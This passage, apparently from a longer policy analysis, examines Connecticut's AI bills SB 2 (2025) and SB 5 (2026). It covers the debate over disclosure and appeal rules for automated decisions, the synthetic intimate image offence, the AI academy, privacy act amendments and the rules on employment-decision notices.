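The Connecticut General Assembly's text of SB 1249 also included an odd exception. The measure did not apply if a company gave someone access to a generative AI system and clearly disclosed that the system was not human. Licensed professionals also had to say that the system was not giving professional advice. Suppose a letting agent's chatbot wrongly told disabled callers that no flats were free. An agent who had disclosed that callers were dealing with a chatbot could at least have argued that the system was to blame, though a court might well have rejected the argument.

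CBIA's *AI Legislation Targets Innovation Economy* (2025) supported the governor's bill and called for a practical plan for the sandbox and investment in early-stage companies. The General Law Committee approved the bill by 20 votes to 1 on 21 March, the same day it approved SB 2. The governor's bill reached the Senate calendar on 9 April and went no further, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's record.

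Maroney nevertheless adopted part of the governor's proposal. The committee version of SB 2 had set detailed rules for a sandbox, which the governor's budget office called "overly prescriptive". Senate Amendment A replaced them with the governor's sandbox plan, copied almost word for word, but left out the investment fund and the measure on defences.

### Maroney's replies

Maroney mainly argued that biased systems were already making decisions about people. He cited University of Washington research that found AI tools for screening CVs strongly favoured white-sounding and male names. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) adds, without naming the surveys, that 80 to 88 per cent of companies used AI in employment decisions and 50 to 70 per cent of large landlords used it to screen tenants. These figures don't measure how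 often the tools discriminated.

The University of Washington finding was a good argument against the view that existing law was enough. When a tool ranks thousands of CVs and marks down those with certain names, a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. But the finding supported the committee bill much better than the bill the Senate passed. Under the Senate's version, the applicant would have learned that AI had contributed to the decision, but nobody would have had to check the tool for bias.

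Maroney also cited the history of social media, saying that legislators had responded to it slowly and linking its spread from about 2010 to a rise in social anxiety. When Hwang asked the Senate, "What if we're wrong?", Maroney replied, "What if we are right?" At the February hearing, Representative Roland Lemar, his co-chair on the General Law Committee, had made a similar point to O'Keefe, citing research that regulation works best when it starts at the beginning of an industrial revolution, before habits become entrenched. O'Keefe did not respond. The comparison with social media is a reason not to wait indefinitely, but it does not help much in choosing which rules to adopt first.

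### The objections that remained after the amendment

The Senate's changes did not satisfy CBIA. Its main specific complaint, in *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025), was that human review could prove burdensome because companies would have to hold a meeting with everyone who objected to a decision.

The bill did not require a meeting, and it would have allowed appeals only over incorrect personal data. A borrower could have appealed if, for example, the lender's records showed a debt that the borrower had already paid.

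CBIA had a better point about the work of checking which appeals were valid. People could have wrongly claimed that their data were incorrect, and the company would have had to check. A large employer would also have had to send reasons to everyone it rejected with the help of AI, which might well have taken more work than the appeals. But CBIA did not estimate how much work either task would take, and its *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025) still objected to human review after the bill had died.

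The fear that companies would leave the state also made little sense for the amended bill. The rules on high-risk systems applied to companies that did business in Connecticut and used those systems to make decisions about its residents. A lender would not have escaped the rules by moving from Hartford to Boston if it kept lending to people in Connecticut. A New Haven start-up that sold CV-scoring software only to employers in Texas, for use on Texans, would have had no disclosure duties under the bill even if it stayed. The programmers Lamont feared losing mostly build systems, and the amendment had removed nearly all the duties on developers.

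Two versions of the argument are still plausible. Companies might have withdrawn some products from a market of 3.5 million people rather than write special notices for it. Investors might also have taken the bill as a sign of stricter laws to come, whatever it required. The second version is hard to prove or disprove, but investors would have had some reason to expect stricter laws, because Maroney had said publicly that he would return to the discrimination rules.

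The cost to the state was a smaller issue. Government Technology reported that nonpartisan legislative staff estimated it at $3 million or more for the budget year beginning on 1 July. That figure matches the committee bill better than the version the Senate passed. The itemised first-year costs in the Connecticut General Assembly's fiscal note on the committee bill add up to roughly $3.1 million to $3.5 million. The costs in its note on the Senate-passed bill add up to at most about $1.8 million for the state, plus at least $900,000 for regional education centres to teach AI literacy. Both notes leave some items without a price, and neither estimates what businesses would have spent.

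Regulation made up only a small part of either total. The attorney general would have needed seven new employees to enforce the committee bill, costing about $674,000 with benefits in the first year. He would have needed up to three for the Senate-passed bill, costing up to $309,000. The largest item in the committee bill was a computer model for simulating public policy, at $1 million or more. The largest in the Senate-passed bill was a plan for an AI safety institute, at up to $1 million.

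### Colorado, Virginia and Congress

Events in other states gave Ritter and Lamont some support. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed his state's law in 2024 "with reservations", and by February 2025 he was seeking revisions. At the time of the hearing, Virginia's legislature had just passed a bill with similar aims to SB 2, and Maroney could still hope that a second state would join Colorado, but Governor Glenn Youngkin later vetoed the Virginia bill.

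The setbacks in Connecticut and Colorado showed that a broad law against algorithmic discrimination was politically difficult to pass and to keep unchanged. Neither state had put such a law into effect, so their experience could not show whether it would drive businesses away. In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its law before any company had to comply.

Colorado and Virginia were also poor comparisons for the bill before the House. They had written laws that, like the committee bill, included duties to prevent discrimination, and Maroney had dropped those duties. Connecticut would not have been the first state to require disclosure, because Utah had required people in regulated occupations to disclose their use of AI since 2024. Ritter ignored both Utah and Colorado when he spoke of being "the first state to regulate AI."

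The federal government created more serious uncertainty. Republicans in the US House of Representatives had proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and they passed it as part of a budget bill the week after the Connecticut Senate's vote. MultiState concluded that the moratorium would probably block enforcement of even the reduced disclosure rules in SB 2. Connecticut's House therefore had to decide on the bill without knowing whether the state could enforce it.

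Legislators disagreed about whether to leave AI regulation to Congress. Candelora thought a single state could not regulate AI and that Congress should do it. Looney said he would accept waiting for national rules, but Congress and the White House were very unlikely to produce any. O'Keefe had not disputed in February that federal rules were very unlikely, so he was left arguing that Connecticut should wait for its neighbours. Rhode Island, New York and Massachusetts were all considering bills, but none would act if each state waited for the others.

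On 1 July, less than a month after SB 2 died, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The vote removed one practical reason for having delayed Connecticut's rules. The risk of acting in June had been fairly small anyway. The bill's disclosure rules would not have taken effect until October 2026, so legislators could have amended or repealed them first, during the 2026 session.

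## What became law in 2025 and 2026

Two parts of SB 2, a crime of spreading synthetic intimate images and funding for an online AI academy, became law in June 2025 even though the bill had died. Legislators put both into the two-year state budget, House Bill 7287, which became Public Act 25-168 (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning the State Budget*, 2025). The Senate gave the budget final passage on 3 June, the day before SB 2 died, and Lamont signed it on 30 June, according to LegiPlex (2025). A separate privacy act, SB 1295, created some rights that resembled SB 2's disclosure rules. Much of the rest did not become law until 2026, when Lamont and Maroney agreed on a new bill.

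### Synthetic intimate images

Connecticut already had a crime of spreading a real intimate image without the person's consent. SB 2 would have added a parallel crime for fake images, and a stand-alone bill, SB 1440, contained identical provisions. BillTrack50's *An Act Concerning Unlawful Dissemination Of An Intimate Synthetically Created Image* (2025) lists SB 1440 as dead on 4 June. The budget act, rather than either bill, created the offence.

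The Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the Senate-passed bill sets out the elements. A person would have committed the crime only if all of these were true:

- They intentionally spread an image of someone's uncovered intimate parts, or of someone having sexual intercourse.
- The person in the image had not consented.
- They knew the image was synthetic and intended viewers to believe that it really showed that person.
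- The person suffered harm, which could mean ridicule, financial injury or serious emotional distress.

The image also had to show an identifiable person and be "virtually indistinguishable" from a real picture. The enacted offence, which has the same name, took effect on 1 October 2025 and can cover fakes made without AI. MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Connecticut* lists intentionally disseminating the image and knowing that it is synthetic among the offence's elements, and CT Mirror adds lack of consent.

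The requirement of intent to deceive is the most restrictive element in SB 2's wording. A student who posted a fake nude of a classmate with the caption "made with AI" could have argued that he had not meant to fool anyone, though the caption would have done little to reduce her humiliation.

SB 2 and SB 1440 set the same penalties, which depended on how the person spread the image and whether they had meant to harm the victim when they made or obtained it.

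| | No intent to harm | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with someone by any means | Up to 30 days in prison and a $250 fine | Up to 364 days and $2,000 |
| Sent to several people online or by phone | Up to three months and $500 | Felony: up to five years and $5,000 |

The Office of Chief Public Defender had opposed the February draft of this section, though it was neutral on the rest of SB 2. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's report on the hearing, the office objected to making it a felony to send an image to more than one person. It also warned that the section was vague and could lead to uneven enforcement and First Amendment challenges, and asked the committee to delete it.

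The Senate's wording dealt with the complaint about felonies, because someone who forwarded a fake to a group chat without meaning to harm the victim would have faced a misdemeanour charge. The requirements of deception and actual harm should also have made the crime easier to defend on free speech grounds, because they excluded satire that nobody was meant to believe. The vagueness objection was harder to meet, since a court would still have had to decide how realistic a fake must be to count as "virtually indistinguishable" from a photograph. Redrafting could not have answered the office's other complaint, that the section criminalised conduct that was not yet a crime, because the section's purpose was to create a new crime.

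From 1 October 2026, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Establishing a Civil Action* (2026) lets victims go to court without waiting for a prosecutor. They can seek an order to stop an image from spreading further and damages, including for emotional distress. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's summary, they have to show that the person knowingly spread the image with intent to harm them. That is a stricter test than SB 2 had set for its lesser offences.

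### The AI academy

The Senate-passed bill gave the state's Board of Regents for Higher Education until the end of 2025 to set up the Connecticut AI Academy on behalf of Charter Oak State College, a public online college. The academy was to offer courses on using AI responsibly, with material for teenagers, teachers, small businesses and non-profits, and to award certificates and badges. The bill also required state agencies to publicise the academy to unemployed people, small firms, public housing residents and parents in the state's home-visiting programmes.

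Some agencies had reservations. Labor Commissioner Dante Bartolomeo told the committee that the department did not train people directly, so it could not add AI courses to workforce programmes. Notifying everyone who claimed unemployment benefits would also cost money that was not in Lamont's proposed budget. Scott Gaul, the state's chief data officer, thought the course requirements were too prescriptive.

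The budget provided $500,000 for the academy, CT Mirror reported. It also gave $25,000 for AI training at the Boys and Girls Club of Milford, Maroney's home city, and $75,000 for pilot programmes at three Boys and Girls Clubs. These small sums paid for a part of SB 2 that few people had opposed in principle.

### The privacy act

Lamont signed SB 1295 on 25 June 2025, according to Kim's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*. It became Public Act 25-113, *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). The act also covers subjects unrelated to AI, such as the delivery of lottery tickets. Most of its changes to the Connecticut Data Privacy Act took effect from July 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year*.

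A company's privacy notice must now state whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models, according to the law firm Covington's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute* (2025). *Connecticut Quietly Adds AI Disclosure Mandate to Consumer Privacy Law* (2025), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that the duty applies whatever the model is for, but that the act does not define a large language model. The version of SB 2 that the Senate passed would have required companies to tell people when they were using AI on them, but not whether their data had helped to train it.

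The changes on automated decisions came closer to SB 2. Previously, people could opt out of profiling (automated analysis of their personal data) only when it contributed to a "solely" automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The new wording covers "any" automated decision. PYMNTS concluded that companies can no longer avoid the rule by involving a human in name only. CT Mirror reported that the right to opt out covers decisions about housing, insurance, health care, education, criminal justice and employment. People can also question an automated decision and, if it concerns housing, correct inaccurate information and have the decision reconsidered.

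Suppose a landlord's software rejects a tenant because of an eviction record that belongs to someone else. Under SB 2, the landlord's statement of reasons could have alerted her to the mistake, and she could have appealed. SB 1295 also lets her correct the record and have the decision reconsidered, but she has to know enough to question the decision. The right to correct the data before a new decision applies only to housing, so SB 1295 offers less to a borrower in the same position. But it covers insurance and health care, which Maroney had taken out of SB 2.

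SB 1295 also requires companies to complete impact assessments when they use profiling to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Covington notes that these are separate from the data protection assessments the privacy act already required, and that they must describe, among other things, the system's intended uses. Maroney had dropped similar assessments from SB 2 to get it through the Senate, six weeks before Lamont signed SB 1295.

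Legislators may not have taken these provisions from SB 2, despite the similarity. They had already revised the privacy act in 2023, and the attorney general had recommended further changes in the enforcement reports of 2024 and 2025, as Kim notes. The Senate-passed version of SB 2 changed the privacy act only in its lists of exempt organisations and data.

### What fell away in 2025

The most important loss was the disclosure and appeal rules. SB 2 would also have required employers filing the notice that federal law already requires before mass layoffs to disclose whether the layoffs were related to AI or other technological change.

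The plan for an AI safety institute also failed. The state would have hired a Connecticut consortium of public and private bodies to design the institute, which was to develop standards for applying AI safely and provide test data, tools for detecting bias and isolated environments for testing systems. The consortium would also have advised legislators on how the state might certify that companies complied with AI laws.

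SB 2's failure also ended its plans for the sandbox, a working group on future legislation, and AI lessons from kindergarten to grade eight in certain districts. A labour bill, SB 1484, failed too. It would have required employers to complete an impact assessment before using high-risk AI on their workers.

### The agreement of 2026

Maroney's next bill, SB 5, followed much the same path as SB 2 until it reached the House. The General Law Committee held a hearing on 4 March 2026 and approved a substitute on 16 March. On 21 April, Maroney replaced the whole text with an amendment, and the Senate passed the bill that day 32 to 4, the same margin as in 2025. Rob Sampson, who had voted against SB 2, complained that he had only just received the bill. Tony Hwang, who had also voted against SB 2, again warned that it could hold back businesses. Stephen Harding, the Republican leader, thought Congress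 should handle the matter.

This time the House passed the bill, by 131 votes to 17 on 1 May, and Lamont signed it on 27 May as Public Act 26-15, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) and International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). The latter attributes the bill's success in the House to a deal between Lamont and Maroney.

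The amendment incorporated parts of two bills that Lamont supported, SB 86 on a regulatory sandbox and HB 5037 on young people's use of social media and chatbots. CT Mirror reported that the changes seemed aimed at winning him over, and that the new approach mostly avoided placing new requirements on the state's businesses. Lamont's office said before the House vote that the bill "provides helpful clarity and promotes user safety in specific use cases". Maroney had proposed a general law on AI in important decisions in 2025, but he now accepted rules for particular uses, including hiring, which had been an important part of SB 2.

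Much of the act covers subjects that SB 2 did not. It requires safeguards in companion chatbots, with stricter rules for minors. It also limits personalised social media feeds for children and protects employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

### What returned

Some of the economic development measures came back nearly word for word, with later deadlines. Others returned in much reduced form, including a few that Maroney had cut from the committee bill before the 2025 Senate vote. The table compares the 2025 proposals with the Connecticut General Assembly's text of SB 5.

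| | SB 2 in 2025 | SB 5 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI academy | Set up by the end of 2025 | Similar duties, with some additions; set up by the end of 2026 |
| Layoff notices | From October 2025 | Same requirement, from October 2026 |
| Regulatory sandbox | Plan due in January 2026 | Plan due in January 2028, after contact with other states about a shared programme |
| Working group | Report due in February 2026 | Report due in February 2027 |
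| Safety institute | Plan due in February 2026 | None |
| Marking synthetic content | Committee bill only: marks that consumers could detect | Data on origin inside images, audio and video from large public AI systems, from October 2026 |

The closest equivalent to the safety institute is a pilot programme that starts in July 2027. The state will approve up to five independent organisations to check AI models against good practice. Developers can use a favourable result as evidence if someone sues them over an injury or property damage, unless they acted recklessly or misled the organisation. They cannot use it against the attorney general. The punitive-damages drafts of May 2025 had also offered companies that followed good practice some protection in private lawsuits.

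SB 5 also brought back a public-sector version of the impact assessment. State agencies that buy AI technology must complete an assessment and publish it at least sixty days before they start using the technology. The committee bill had not required private deployers to publish their assessments.

### Notice before an employment decision

SB 2's advance notices returned only for employment decisions. The rules cover hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and certain other decisions, but not scheduling or productivity monitoring. That exclusion could cause disputes if, for example, a warehouse disciplines a worker because of a score from its monitoring software. Discipline is covered, but the employer might argue that the decision concerns productivity monitoring and is exempt.

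The employer must tell people when they are interacting with the technology, unless that is obvious. Before the decision, it must give them a written notice stating the tool's trade name and purpose, the types and sources of personal data the tool will use, and how it will assess the data. The notice required by the Senate-passed version of SB 2 did not have to name the tool or describe the data. A developer that marketed or sold the tool for such decisions must supply the information the employer needs. Companies may withhold trade secrets but must say that they are doing so and why.

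SB 5 does not require employers to explain a rejection, let the applicant correct the data, or allow an appeal. The Senate had approved all three requirements in 2025.

The test for which tools count has also changed. A tool's output must now "meaningfully" alter the outcome, whereas under the Senate-passed bill it only had to be capable of doing so. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice may claim that the software's scores did not meet that standard, but it would have to argue this from the facts, because the act does not automatically exclude tools when a human is involved.

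In one respect the new rules are broader, because they do not repeat the Senate-passed bill's exemptions for hospitals and federal contractors.

The duties apply to tools that employers deploy on or after 1 October 2027, a year after those sections take effect. The act defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, so an employer that started using one in September 2027 might argue that it never has to send notices. A court could reasonably decide that each round of hiring is a new use. Only the attorney general can enforce the rules, and for violations up to the end of 2027 he may first give the employer sixty days to correct the problem.

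### Discrimination

The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination did not return. SB 5's original statement of purpose included making certain uses of automated employment tools an unlawful discriminatory practice. The enacted text instead provides that using such a tool is no defence to a discrimination complaint against an employer. In 2025, Lamont's SB 1249 had applied the same idea to almost every kind of legal claim.

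A court or the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities may also consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, the results, and how the employer responded. Careful testing could help an employer defend itself, but the act does not say how much weight to give this evidence. The evidence could also hurt an employer that found a problem and ignored it, so an employer that expects bad results may prefer not to test.

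SB 5 would require the retailer in the earlier example to notify all 5,000 applicants in writing if it deployed its software after October 2027. A woman who had taken time off to care for children might learn from the notice that the software would examine her employment history, and perhaps that it would mark her down for gaps. That could help her challenge a rejection, because the retailer could not escape liability by blaming the software. But SB 5 would not require the retailer to tell her why it had rejected her, or to check whether the software had wrongly turned down 1,200 women like her.
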